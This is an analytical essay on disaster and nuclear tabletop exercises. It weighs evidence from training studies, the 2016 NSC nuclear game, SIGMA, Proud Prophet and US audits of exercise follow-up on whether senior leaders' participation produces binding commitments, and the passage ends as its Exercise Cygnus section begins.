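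Missing answers can also make an exercise look more effective than it was. In *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, a study of staff at care homes and similar facilities, 52 people took part, but only 30 completed the questionnaires both before and after. All 30 agreed that the exercise had made them readier to manage an outbreak. If none of the other 22 agreed, the share would fall to 58%. That assumption is extreme, but people who found the exercise useless had less reason to fill in a second form. Other studies have far less missing data. *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtained data from 85 of the 90 nurses in a tabletop competition in China.

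Half of the 30 care staff had never managed an outbreak of a respiratory disease other than COVID-19. Beginners have the most to learn, so an experienced emergency manager would probably gain less from the same exercise. A governor is harder to classify, because someone with 30 years' experience in politics may never have managed rotating power cuts.

Most researchers also test participants too early to know whether the effects last. In a typical study, *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* (Cha and Lee, 2023), 29 Korean nurses knew more about infectious diseases after lectures, drills and a tabletop exercise than before. This shows that they were paying attention, but not what they would remember during an outbreak two years later.

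Longer follow-up is possible. After a virtual smallpox exercise for 26 paediatricians and public health staff from four American states, So and colleagues surveyed the participants again at one month and six months. Independent evaluators also recorded what happened during the exercise. In a randomised trial in Haiti, researchers interviewed 480 residents before three days of disaster training and again three and seven months later. If researchers can follow hundreds of residents, a government could telephone 20 senior officials six months after an exercise and ask who has the authority to cut the power.

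Studying participants in a real disaster is much harder. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* is a rare attempt to do so, with healthcare staff after the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Savoia and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* that large emergencies are so uncommon that researchers have few cases to analyse statistically. By 2014, the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, and had plenty of anecdotes about better responses but little systematic data for comparing programmes.

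### Does the rank of the players change the result?

None of the studies described so far compared players of different seniority on the same exercise. The studies reviewed by Emaliyawati and colleagues compared tabletop exercises with lectures, a film, written instructions, another simulation or no training, and one compared online with face-to-face sessions. A comparison by seniority may exist outside these reviews.

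Some of the research involves senior people. Mahdi and colleagues include a workshop and tabletop exercise for health ministry representatives from four Latin American countries. Its organisers tested participants before and after, surveyed them again later, and covered three of the four levels of Kirkpatrick's scale. The participants' roles were closer to a governor's than those in most of the research, and the exercise shows that officials will take tests when asked. But there was no matching group of junior officials, so the results can't show whether rank made any difference.

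*Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation in coastal Karnataka* (2026) comes closer to a comparison. The organisers trained emergency clinicians, hospital administrators and community workers in India, and reported that knowledge and perceived readiness may have improved in all three groups. But each group had its own version of the training. For instance, clinicians learned to treat burns and blast injuries, while administrators covered contingency planning. Any larger gain among administrators could therefore have been due to their seniority, their course or how little they knew at the start.

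Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, ran 31 tabletop exercises with state and local health departments. According to a review by Chambers and colleagues, they warned that some participants are less comfortable making mistakes in front of certain people. They recommended putting people with similar levels of responsibility in small groups that then report to one another. Another team in the review noted that splitting people by role can leave a group unable to answer some of the questions. In the ice storm, no one at a table of control-room managers could say whether the regulator would waive the 30-day rule.

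These researchers did not set out to measure binding commitments, and a nurse's test score is a poor guide to whether a governor would fund a repair. Their research therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that principals have to take part. It does count against the stronger claim some people make, that an exercise without senior leaders is a waste of time, since nurses and firefighters evidently learn from exercises that no minister attends.

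An organiser planning a series of similar exercises could directly test whether inviting principals instead of deputies leads to more binding commitments. They could toss a coin for each exercise to decide which group to invite, then count a year later how many exercises of each kind had led to a binding commitment. If the true rates were 60% with principals and 20% with deputies, the organiser would need about 20 exercises in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. If the rates were 40% and 20%, they would need about 80 in each group. A national government would struggle to arrange that many exercises with ministers, but a programme for city mayors or hospital chief executives might manage it.

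## Games played by leaders compared with games played by others

Nobody has run a randomized experiment of this kind with ministers. The closest comparison is from 2016, when the US government gave the same nuclear scenario first to deputies and then to principals, and the two groups chose differently.

### One nuclear scenario, two committees

In the summer of 2016, the members of the National Security Council, which advises the American president, secretly played a game about a limited Russian nuclear attack. The journalist Fred Kaplan revealed the game in his book *The Bomb* (2020). American officials worried about a Russian strategy known as "escalate to de-escalate", in which Russia would use a small nuclear weapon to halt a war it was losing. In the game, Russia invades one of the Baltic states and NATO fights back successfully. Russia then fires a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO troops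 or at a base in Germany, and the players have to decide what the United States does next.

The Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main departments and agencies, played first. According to The Insider's *Not waiting but preparing*, which summarises Kaplan's account, they began by discussing which nuclear weapons to use and where. Then Colin Kahl, Vice President Biden's security adviser, questioned whether they should use any. He argued that Russia would have just broken a taboo that had held since 1945, so the United States could unite the world against it. A nuclear reply would lose that chance and would not end the war sooner. After hours of debate the committee, including two of the most senior American generals, agreed that at least the first response should be conventional. Schlosser's *The threat of nuclear war is growing by the day* reports that one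 of the deputies, Avril Haines, suggested printing T-shirts with the slogan "Deputies should run the world".

A month later the Principals Committee, made up of cabinet secretaries and military chiefs, played the game. Someone again proposed a conventional response. Ashton Carter, the defence secretary, replied that America's alliances depend on the belief that it would answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear attack, and most of the group agreed with him.

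The principals then struggled to choose a target. Hitting Kaliningrad, which is Russian territory, might bring a strike on American soil, and hitting the invading troops would kill civilians in an allied country. They settled on Belarus, a Russian ally that had played no part in the invasion. The game stopped there, and Kaplan says in a radio interview, WJCT's *The threat of nuclear war hangs over the Russia-Ukraine crisis* (2022), that nobody wanted to play the next step. In Pournelle's terms, this was closer to a tabletop exercise than a wargame because Russia never got to reply.

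### Why two sessions prove little

One session with each group is too little evidence to conclude that principals are more willing than deputies to use nuclear weapons. If rank made no difference and any group of officials had a 50% chance of choosing a nuclear reply, two sessions would disagree half the time. If the chance were 70%, they would disagree 42% of the time. Even if principals always chose nuclear weapons and deputies never did, an organiser would need four sessions with each group before the difference was statistically significant by the usual standard.

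The sessions differed in more than rank. Kaplan told Stover (2020), in *Trump's nuclear insecurities and other secrets from the author of "The Bomb"*, that the principals "roundly rejected the deputies' view", so they probably knew what the deputies had decided. If so, they were reviewing their subordinates' recommendation rather than considering the problem fresh. The second session also included someone who was not a principal. Antony Blinken, who declined to take sides, was the second-ranking official at the State Department.

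One speaker seems to have mattered a great deal in each session. If Kahl had been absent, the deputies might have spent their session choosing targets.

All of these accounts go back to Kaplan, but they don't quite agree. In the radio interview, "everybody else around the table" opposed the conventional option, which conflicts with the description of Blinken as undecided. The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real* reports that a majority of the principals agreed "quickly", while The Insider describes a compromise that most of them "eventually" supported. The Arms Control Association's review of the book says that Kaplan's recent chapters draw on new reporting and interviews, but that his sympathies clearly lie with civilian leaders who tried to restrain nuclear planning. Those sympathies don't necessarily make him wrong about who said what, but they may lead him to make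 the deputies sound a little wiser than they were.

The deputies seem to have found most of the considerations that later came up among their bosses, since both groups heard the case for a conventional reply and both struggled to name a sensible target. However, the deputies gave less weight to the credibility of American promises to allies. Rank could explain this, since a defence secretary has to face allied ministers in person, but so could personal differences between Carter and Kahl. Either way, an organiser takes a large risk by presenting the deputies' answer as a forecast of what the principals would do.

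None of these accounts mentions a changed war plan or any other commitment that followed from either session, so we can learn from the episode what participants chose during the sessions but very little about whether they acted on those choices afterwards.

### When the defence secretary plays himself

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, visited the headquarters of Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, and played himself in a short exercise. In the scenario, Russia again used a low-yield weapon against a NATO site, and a stand-in president ordered a limited nuclear strike on a Russian target. A former senior Air Force officer told The Cipher Brief that Esper's participation was highly unusual. Presidents and defence secretaries hear briefings on such games but normally do not play in them, because they might one day have to make the real decision. This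 is a version of the reluctance that Stern described.

Esper's presence also affected how the exercise was received abroad. A member of the Russian parliament's defence committee complained that the exercise was meant to get the public used to the idea of a nuclear strike between Russia and NATO. Russian politicians may complain about any American nuclear exercise, but a minister's involvement makes the complaint more persuasive. This drawback of inviting a principal matters a good deal when a rival government is watching, though it hardly arises in an exercise about an ice storm.

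### SIGMA and the war in Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series of games, called SIGMA, about the growing conflict in Vietnam. They have become a standard example of leaders rehearsing a disaster and then failing to avoid it. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy. The games repeatedly led to the conclusions that bombing alone would not win the war, that the United States could not win a limited war, and that it could not control how the conflict escalated.

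The most famous game is SIGMA II-64, held at the Pentagon in September 1964 and documented in the Joint War Games Agency's 199-page *Sigma II-64 final report*. In the archived *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy*, Smith suggests holding the game in mid-September, and Bundy agrees to take part.

The Hoover Institution, which holds many of the records, says the games accurately predicted when America would begin its bombing campaign and when the Marines would land at Da Nang. But some of the players were also helping to plan the war, so their predictions of what America would do next partly reflected their own intentions. The games also produced a great many predictions over six years, and people remember the correct ones. The forecast that bombing would fail is more impressive, because it depended on how North Vietnam would respond, which nobody in the Pentagon controlled.

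The warnings didn't stop the escalation. Sustained bombing of North Vietnam began in March 1965, and the Marines landed the same month, about six months after SIGMA II-64. If Bundy and his colleagues understood what they had seen in the game, having very senior players was not enough to change policy. I hold this conclusion only fairly strongly, because President Johnson, who made the final decisions, is not among the players that War on the Rocks names. On a strict definition, the principal was missing. The games may also have made officials more cautious about steps they never took, such as invading the North, and their recorded actions wouldn't show that.

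A later game in the series, SIGMA II-65, allows a rough comparison by rank. Its players were officers from lieutenant colonel to major general and civilians of similar standing. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* contrasts them with the senior or cabinet-level groups that usually played three or four times a year. The SIGMA II-65 players made three moves from 26 to 30 July 1965, and senior officials then watched a video summary and discussed it.

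On 28 July, the third day, Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000, so anything the officers learned that week came too late to inform the most important decision.

If War on the Rocks is right that the answers stayed the same from game to game, then colonels and cabinet-level players reached much the same view of Vietnam. The opposite happened in 2016. The difference may be that the SIGMA answers concerned how the war would go, which a well-informed colonel can judge about as well as a minister. Players in the 2016 game had to decide what the United States should do, and their answers depended on how much they cared about competing goals.

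*SIGMA I-66 Final Report* describes a senior-level game of September 1966 that used both ranks, with one critique for the senior players and a separate one for the "action level", meaning the working-level players. Separate critiques let subordinates speak without the boss in the room, which addresses one of Stern's worries.

### Proud Prophet and the defence secretary

People cite Proud Prophet, a 1983 nuclear wargame, as a success in contrast to SIGMA. In their account, the defence secretary took part, the result horrified him, and American strategy changed.

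The National Defense University ran the game Proud Prophet in June 1983, and its designers built in questions that interested the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, describes several hundred participants from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department, who played around the clock for 12 days. One team played the Soviet Union, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The other used NATO's existing doctrine and a modified version of the real American nuclear war plan. Weinberger and General John Vessey, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, were the ultimate decision-makers, but Phillip Karber stood in for Weinberger and a retired general, Ray Sitton, stood in for Vessey.

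*Nuclear War Games* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024) quotes an essay describing a point in a war game when Paris, London and every major German city had already been destroyed. Casualties exceeded those of the Second World War, though the fighting was still mostly "tactical", and the players had become angry.

The claim about strategy is much harder to support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* recounts that Weinberger signed guidance in March 1982 embracing the idea of a "protracted nuclear war", and that President Reagan ordered the military in May to develop the ability to sustain one, so there was a policy the game could have changed. Convincing evidence that it did would be a later order that dropped this idea because of the game, or a statement from Weinberger that the game had changed his mind. A milder tone in later speeches is not enough, because Reagan had already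 said in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Later in 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow, and either event could have made American leaders more careful.

Proud Prophet should not count as a confirmed case of a principal's participation changing policy. Even better evidence of its influence would not clearly show that principals have to play. Weinberger had the final say but sent someone else to attend the 12-day game, so any influence would fit at least as well with the weaker claim that someone with authority has to be involved at some point.

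### Do elites respond differently from everyone else?

Experiments have larger samples than these games but test a narrower question. Kertzer (2022) gathered studies that ran parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens. In a typical experiment, half the respondents read one version of a scenario and half read another, which might add that an ally has asked for help. The difference between the two groups' answers is the effect of that information. Kertzer made 162 comparisons between the effect on elites and the effect on citizens.

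After correction for the number of tests, only 19 of the 162 comparisons (11.7%) showed a statistically significant difference. Without that correction, 162 tests at the usual threshold would produce about eight false positives even if elites and citizens were identical. In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) reanalysed the data and found that the result survived many robustness tests. Kertzer also found that elites and the public hold similar views on foreign policy after adjusting for demographic differences.

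This is encouraging for anyone who has to use stand-ins, but the 11.7% is a count of significant results and doesn't measure how large the differences were. Small studies miss real differences. In a hypothetical experiment, 200 officials and 1,000 citizens answer yes or no, and opinion is fairly evenly split. The effect of the new information would have to differ between the two groups by about 22 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would usually miss a gap of 10 points, which could easily decide a vote in a small committee.

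Two groups can also respond identically to new information and still make different choices. Suppose an ally's request raises support for military action from 60% to 70% among officials, and from 40% to 50% among citizens. The request adds ten points in both groups, but most officials favour action with or without it, while citizens never reach a majority. The deputies and the principals could have differed in this way in 2016.

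Comparisons of elites with citizens may be a poor guide to exercises for other reasons. Ministers and their deputies are both elites, so such comparisons provide little evidence of how the two differ. A person who fills in a survey alone also has no colleague like Kahl to change the direction of the discussion.

Wargames come closer to real decisions in this respect. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, argue that wargames have "ecological validity", meaning that the setting resembles the one in which people actually decide. The paper is about method and does not estimate the effect of rank. But it points out that researchers can run their own games or study old ones in archives, and the archives look promising here. At three or four senior games a year, a decade of the Joint War Games Agency's work would supply 30 to 40 sessions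 to compare with those played by colonels. Researchers could record the players' ranks and whether they chose to escalate. The comparison would be rough because the topics would differ, but it would be much better than one based on two sessions about the Baltic.

### What a stand-in can reproduce

A good stand-in can probably reproduce most of a leader's analysis. Deputies in 2016 found the main arguments, and the SIGMA games suggest that mid-ranking officers could foresee the course of a war. In the ice storm, the governor's chief of staff would discover the 30-day rule as quickly as the governor, because it blocks both in the same way.

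Stand-ins can also reproduce some of the emotion if the game lasts long enough. Most of the players who became angry in Proud Prophet were not cabinet members. Their anger may not have resembled what a president would feel in a real crisis, and having principals play themselves doesn't remove that uncertainty. Kaplan suggests in his radio interview that a real mushroom cloud might bring everyone to the negotiating table or make them determined to hit back.

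A stand-in can't reliably show how a leader would choose between conflicting goals. This seriously limits any exercise in which officials play cabinet members, as they have in some AI scenarios.

An organiser can at least measure this problem. Suppose the governor's deputy plays the ice storm and faces four hard decisions, such as whether to cut power to the capital before the suburbs. The organiser could privately give the governor the same four decisions and the same information that week, before he hears what his deputy chose. This takes perhaps 20 minutes and avoids the flaw in the 2016 comparison, where the principals probably knew the deputies' answer. If the governor agrees on all four, the deputy is a reasonable substitute for that kind of decision. If the governor would have kept the capital's power on but his deputy cut it, the utility needs to know that before the next storm.

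## Audits of what governments did with the lessons

It is hard to establish whether a minister learned anything from an exercise, but fairly easy to check whether anyone recorded an owner and a deadline for each corrective action. Between 2008 and 2010, two groups of American auditors checked this for exercises held at the top of the federal government. One group worked for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, and the other for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Their findings on whether senior players lead to binding commitments are mostly discouraging.

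### Five exercises a year for the most senior officials

In 1998 Congress paid for a national terrorism exercise and required the key people who would manage the aftermath of a real attack to take part. Until then, top officials had rarely participated fully in such exercises, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned in the Aftermath of Top Officials* (2009). The exercise, Top Officials 2000, simulated a plague outbreak in Denver and a mustard gas attack in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Three more followed in 2003, 2005 and 2007. These were full-scale exercises with responders in the field, but Congress wanted seminars and tabletop exercises to lead up to each one.

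After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the government built a wider National Exercise Program, and the president approved the plan for it in April 2007. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009) describes four tiers:

- **Tier I:** The White House directs five exercises a year. One is a National Level Exercise, in which agencies carry out a response. The other four are Principal Level Exercises, in which senior federal officials discuss an emerging problem.
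- **Tier II:** Federal departments direct up to three exercises a year on government-wide strategy.
- **Tier III:** Federal bodies run other exercises, often for one region or organisation.
- **Tier IV:** States, cities, tribes and companies run their own.

The principal-level exercises were therefore effectively tabletop exercises, but "principal-level" did not mean that cabinet secretaries had to take part. GAO describes the players as senior officials "such as deputy secretaries", and departments had to be ready to send either a principal or a deputy.

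The rules for following up were stricter. Organisers had to issue an after-action report on a Tier I exercise within 180 days, even if participants still disagreed about some issues. They also had to assign responsibility for each corrective action and track it until it was resolved. Departments had to budget for taking part, but GAO mentions no similar requirement to budget for corrective actions.

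### Corrective actions without owners

The Homeland Security Council, a White House body of cabinet secretaries and senior presidential staff, wrote the after-action reports on principal-level exercises. GAO reviewed the four reports that the council produced between April 2007 and August 2008, and three did not meet the programme's requirements. One was still a draft. The other two listed corrective actions but did not always give a deadline or name the official responsible. The fourth report was secret, so GAO did not say whether it met the requirements.

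One of these exercises, in February 2008, dealt with an influenza pandemic. According to the after-action report, the government still had trouble integrating its public communications with its policy. The report recommended that an interagency group address this but named no department or official to make that happen. This is an even weaker commitment than FEMA's model entry for Central City, which at least had dates for planning a seminar.

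The council's staff told GAO that they did not use FEMA's database of corrective actions, or any other procedure, to check whether the actions had been taken. They left that to the departments. FEMA was legally required to track corrective actions but could not order a White House council to report to it. Departments could choose whether to enter issues in the database, because the programme's plan used the word "may".

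These findings count against the claim that having principals take part is enough to produce a binding commitment. Senior officials took part, but some of the resulting actions had no owner. The evidence is thin, because it comes from three reports and a deputy secretary is arguably not a principal. Actions with no named owner may also have been completed, since a department could have fixed the problem without telling the council.

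Partly because of GAO's review, FEMA then identified officials responsible for nearly all the corrective actions in these reports. The names were fairly easy to supply once an outsider asked for them, and nobody had to repeat the exercises with more senior players. But naming a responsible official is only one part of a binding commitment, and FEMA still had no power over the officials it identified.

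In one case, a senior exercise seems to have led to a presidential directive. After the exercise, held in September 2007, the council concluded that top officials needed to hear their options quickly in a disaster, and that their departments should have detailed plans ready to carry out whatever they chose. In December, only three months later, the president required such plans.

However, Congress had already told federal agencies to write operational plans in October 2006, almost a year before the exercise, so the exercise may have hurried along something that was already due. In April 2009, 16 months after the directive, the plans it required were still outstanding, including at least 16 for DHS and FEMA alone, by GAO's count. The case is still the best evidence in these audits that a senior decision-maker can turn a lesson into an instruction, though the president could have signed the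 directive without taking part in the exercise.

### The report that spent a year in approval

The fourth Top Officials exercise, in October 2007, cost about $22 million. It simulated attacks with "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material, in Oregon, Arizona and Guam. More than 650 evaluators took notes. The DHS Office of Inspector General traced what became of their report:

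- **March 2008:** The exercise programme sent its finished report to an interagency committee under the Homeland Security Council.
- **June 2008:** The report went to FEMA for a security review.
- **November 2008:** FEMA sent it to DHS headquarters for final approval.
- **March 2009:** Headquarters had still not approved it.

The writers therefore finished in about five months, within the 180-day limit. When GAO checked in February 2009, more than 15 months after the exercise, their superiors had already taken another year, and the participating agencies still had no final report.

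FEMA officials gave GAO two explanations. DHS had not approved the draft before the change of administration in January 2009, although various departments had. The subject was also politically sensitive, and people who write such reports may face pressure from inside their organisation not to identify weaknesses. Stern has a similar worry about evaluators who find it risky to criticise a minister. Senior exercises may make this problem worse, because a report on the performance of top officials probably needs approval from more people who have something to lose.

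The corrective actions could go ahead before the report came out. A steering committee ranked them in June 2008, a second committee reviewed them in September, and a White House group then approved them and assigned them to departments. But in March 2009 the database contained no updates on any of them. Some departments may have made progress without recording it, but nobody at FEMA could have known about it.

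### A problem found three times

DHS's system of threat levels was supposed to show officials and the public which precautions to take. The after-action report on the 2003 exercise described uncertainty about what to do at each level. In 2005 participants still did not understand the system or use it consistently. In 2007 its purpose, definitions and consequences were still unclear.

The programme's managers told the inspector general that the solution involved policy questions beyond their office's authority. That is a good reason to involve principals at some point, since an exercise office can't rewrite national policy. But three exercises named after top officials had not led to a decision. Although the Homeland Security Council made the problem a priority after the third exercise, by early 2009 nobody had decided whether the database would track it.

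One reply is that top officials were never fully involved. In August 2007, ten weeks before the exercise, the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, wrote to cabinet and agency heads, asking any who had not assigned an executive to the steering committee to do so. By the end of the exercise some still had not, and some had not budgeted for taking part. Committee members reported a perception that the exercises focused too much on DHS's objectives and had little value for everyone else.

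This reply is partly convincing. The gaps mainly concern planning and staff, and a cabinet secretary whose department skipped the planning meetings could still have taken part in the exercise. But the gaps suggest that a legal requirement to attend cannot make a department care about the result. If departments thought the exercise served somebody else's goals, they had little reason to spend money on its lessons.

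### Ten actions out of 54

Congress asked for a second review, this time of what changed after the 2007 exercise. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA’s Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010) reports 54 corrective actions, ten of which FEMA carried into the next national exercise, in 2009.

The other 44 of the 54 actions did not fit the 2009 exercise, which was about preventing terrorists from entering the country and had no response or recovery phase. Of these, 19 concerned recovery, 12 response and 12 radiological events, and one lay outside the scope of the 2007 exercise. FEMA said that other departments had covered some of the remaining subjects. For example, the Department of Energy ran an exercise on a dirty bomb in a city, and the Environmental Protection Agency ran one on long-term recovery from such an attack.

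FEMA has good reason to change the exercise's subject each year, since a country that rehearsed only dirty bombs would be unprepared for much else. But this means nobody retests most fixes soon after making them. If the ice storm exercise leads to a new rule on exempt customers and next year's exercise is about a flood, the rule may not be tested until a real ice storm.

Of the ten actions, three begin with "consider", one with "evaluate" and one with "investigate". For instance, one asks agencies to consider using web conferences and chat rooms to supplement conference calls. A tracking system is of little use for these five actions, because an agency can truthfully report one as complete after considering the idea and rejecting it.

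The inspector general found several other weaknesses:

- Some departments had not named anyone to oversee their corrective actions.
- When a named person left, the department often appointed no replacement.
- FEMA had no power to enforce anything, and the inspector general could find no explicit law or executive order that required departments to complete the work.
- FEMA's managers admitted that running the exercises had received more emphasis than fixing what they exposed.

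Turnover therefore disrupts corrective actions as well as what players learned about one another. An organisation can protect itself by assigning each action to a post and recording who currently holds that post, so that the next general counsel takes over responsibility for the emergency rule.

The inspector general recommended regulations that would make departments name contacts and keep the database up to date. FEMA preferred to work with the White House on something like a presidential directive. It was probably right that a White House order would carry more weight with a cabinet department than a rule from an agency inside another department. But this would have made the White House responsible for enforcement, and its own council had not been tracking its corrective actions.

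### States, a military command and a cyber exercise

FEMA had more influence over the states, because it could attach conditions to their grants. GAO collected 44 after-action reports in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York, Texas and Washington on exercises that used federal grant money. Only 15 included an improvement plan. One state had a plan in every report, and only one had a programme for tracking whether anybody carried out the actions. Officials in one state said that they run many exercises, and that designing the next one tends to take priority over following up on the last.

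GAO warns that the six states do not represent the rest, but they allow a rough comparison by level of government. Two of the three principals' reports that GAO could discuss listed corrective actions, compared with about a third of the states' reports. With only three reports, the difference could be chance. If the true rate for principals were the same as in the states, at least two of three reports would list corrective actions about 27% of the time. GAO also doesn't break down the states' reports by who took part, and some of those exercises may have involved governors.

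The states' record shows that control over grants does not enforce rules unless the funder checks compliance. FEMA required improvement plans and controlled the grants, but its checklist for monitoring grants did not cover improvement plans or the other exercise rules. One of the states told GAO's auditors in February 2009 that it had started a corrective action programme, partly because of their visit.

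A single organisation with a chain of command ought to do better, and Northern Command, the military headquarters that defends American territory and helps civil authorities in disasters, apparently did. GAO's *Homeland Defense* (2009) credits it in the title with "a strong exercise program" and describes a systematic process for corrective actions. But GAO also found that about 20% of the actions Northern Command tracked were being closed too early because of gaps in oversight, which increased the risk that the problems would return.

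GAO recommended verifying each fix in a later exercise or operation before closing it, and recording the reason for closing it. This would be a good practice for any organization. Under it, the emergency rule in the ice storm would stay open until the regulator had used it, at least in a rehearsal, to add a pumping station to the exempt list within an hour.

The best completion rate comes from Cyber Storm, a large simulation of simultaneous cyberattacks that DHS held in February 2006. The department drew eight broad lessons from it and listed 66 activities to address them. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) gives the position more than two years later:

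| Status of activity | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete, with evidence** | 42 | 64% |
| **Reported complete, without enough evidence** | 1 | 2% |
| **Under way, with no completion date** | 16 | 24% |
| **Planned** | 7 | 11% |

In the earlier invented example, organisations initially fixed 30% of the gaps that had an owner. DHS fixed twice that share. A likely reason is that it wrote the list for itself, so it did not need another department's permission to do the work.

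The completion rate of nearly two-thirds somewhat overstates DHS's progress, because some of the activities were easy, such as holding meetings with officials from other governments and companies. When DHS ran a second Cyber Storm in March 2008, many of the difficulties resembled those from the first, though many participants said that the exercise had led them to update their contact lists and improve their ability to respond. The difficulties may have recurred because the hardest activities were still unfinished, or because the completed ones did not solve the problems they were meant to solve.

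### Why the same lessons come back

In *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) investigated why experienced responders can often predict what will go wrong in a disaster. They reviewed government reports on large incidents of the previous two decades and spent a day questioning 11 senior incident managers, whose experience included the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. The same subjects kept coming up, especially command, communications, planning, resource management and public relations.

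Donahue and Tuohy's study excluded reports on exercises, so it can't show whether lessons from exercises fare better or worse than lessons from real disasters. They also acknowledge that their method was informal. But GAO found a similar pattern in exercises. It reviewed 16 after-action reports on high-level federal exercises held from 2005 to 2008, and all 16 called for clearer roles and responsibilities.

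The incident managers blamed some of the trouble on distrust among agencies that compete for budgets all year, and for even scarcer resources when a hurricane arrives. Agencies are supposed to settle who gets what at emergency operations centres, but the managers complained that the people sent there are usually liaisons who cannot make decisions or whom the others do not respect.

That complaint is evidence that participants need authority, since people who can't commit anything will struggle to coordinate. A deputy with delegated authority would solve much of the problem, so the complaint doesn't show that the head of the agency has to attend.

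Money alone may not be enough to fix problems such as poor communications. One manager told Donahue and Tuohy that agencies spend millions on equipment without thinking about how to use it together. Two departments can buy compatible radios and still refuse to share a channel. A corrective action such as "buy radios" is easy to fund, track and close, but it doesn't settle that disagreement.

However, lessons can recur even when people learn from them. The firefighters who struggled with command in Oklahoma City in 1995 were mostly different people from those in New Orleans ten years later. A lesson may also recur because it is hard to act on. Large disasters overwhelm whatever arrangements exist, so a report on one will usually find faults in command and communications, even if the arrangements have improved. To tell whether an organisation had improved, a reviewer would need to measure the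 same thing at each event it responded to, such as how many minutes passed before everyone knew who was in charge.

The threat levels are a stronger example because the same department ran the 2005 and 2007 exercises, the same system caused the confusion, and somebody in Washington could have fixed it with a policy decision.

### What changed after the audits

The government accepted most of the criticism. GAO eventually closed ten of the 11 recommendations in its National Preparedness audit as implemented:

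- FEMA reported that it sent the report on the 2010 national exercise to other agencies for comment within 60 days.
- White House staff told FEMA in 2011 that they were committed to identifying and tracking the corrective actions from principal-level exercises, and departments had to give the status of theirs at a joint conference.
- A new plan in June 2012 required federal agencies to track all corrective actions from the programme in FEMA's database, unless secrecy prevented it.

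The Pentagon also issued guidance in 2011 on verifying corrective actions, and GAO closed all seven of its recommendations on Northern Command.

FEMA rejected one of GAO's recommendations, which was to check whether states that received grants followed the exercise rules, for example with a checklist. FEMA replied in 2010 that the emphasis on compliance had made its exercise manual seem unwieldy and burdensome, which reduced the manual's value. The objection has some merit, since states that already put the next exercise ahead of fixing the problems found in the last one would not welcome more forms. But by rejecting the recommendation, FEMA also gave up its best means of finding out whether states had improvement plans.

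GAO often closed these recommendations because an agency had adopted a rule. For instance, it closed the database recommendation because the 2012 plan required agencies to use the database. This is reasonable for an auditor, but agencies had broken the programme's earlier rules, and a new rule doesn't show how many corrective actions they have completed since. GAO's entries on the National Preparedness audit end in 2013, so they don't include a completion rate for the principal-level exercises of the following decade.

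The reporting system for governments that receive grants was still operating in June 2026, according to FEMA's notice in the Federal Register. In 2009, GAO found only three of 44 reports in the right part of FEMA's database, and the filings FEMA expects should at least give it more to examine than that. But they don't show whether the White House now follows up its own exercises, or whether a state that files a good improvement plan carries it out.

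### Paperwork and performance

An auditor can establish with some confidence that an action in a report has no owner, or that nobody updated a database. It is much harder to tell whether the next response went better, and none of these audits measured that. If the utility chief in the ice storm phoned the regulator the next morning and they agreed on an emergency rule by lunchtime, an auditor would still record a failure if nobody wrote an improvement plan. Another state might have a complete file of 40 actions, each with a name and a date, but not have committed to any change because every action begins with "consider".

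Official measures can make this worse. FEMA judged whether exercises followed its manual partly by checking whether the after-action report analysed the capabilities being tested. A report could pass this check without an improvement plan, so states that wanted a good score had no extra incentive to fix the weaknesses they described in the approved format.

Missing paperwork still matters because an unrecorded commitment is hard to enforce. If a governor loses the next election, his successor can't insist on a promise she has never heard of. A lack of assigned owners and tracking is therefore fairly good evidence that no binding commitment existed, though it is weak evidence about how well the organisation would perform.

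Real disasters are a harsher test, as Britain found when a pandemic followed Exercise Cygnus, its 2016 pandemic exercise. Governments can also test themselves before a disaster by running exercises with little or no notice, which a 2010 draft revision of the American programme gave new emphasis. These exercises could be small. For example, an auditor could call the utility's control room without warning, say that demand will exceed supply by five o'clock, and time how long it takes to reach someone who knows he is allowed to order the cuts.

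## Exercises that were followed by the disaster they rehearsed

Most rehearsed disasters never happen, so nobody finds out whether the rehearsal would have helped. In a few cases the disaster happened within months or years, and investigators then worked out who had taken part in the exercise, what the participants had learned and what anyone had done about it. Britain's Exercise Cygnus has an unusually full record, and it is a good test of the claim about senior decision-makers because ministers took part.

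### Who played in Cygnus

Cygnus, held from 18 to 20 October 2016, was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 more deaths than usual. It centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the body in which British ministers and officials manage national emergencies. For the ministers in those meetings, it was much like a tabletop exercise. It was not strictly one, because the more than 950 participants worked as far as possible where they would in a real pandemic and dealt with one another by email and telephone, according to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the organisers' own report.

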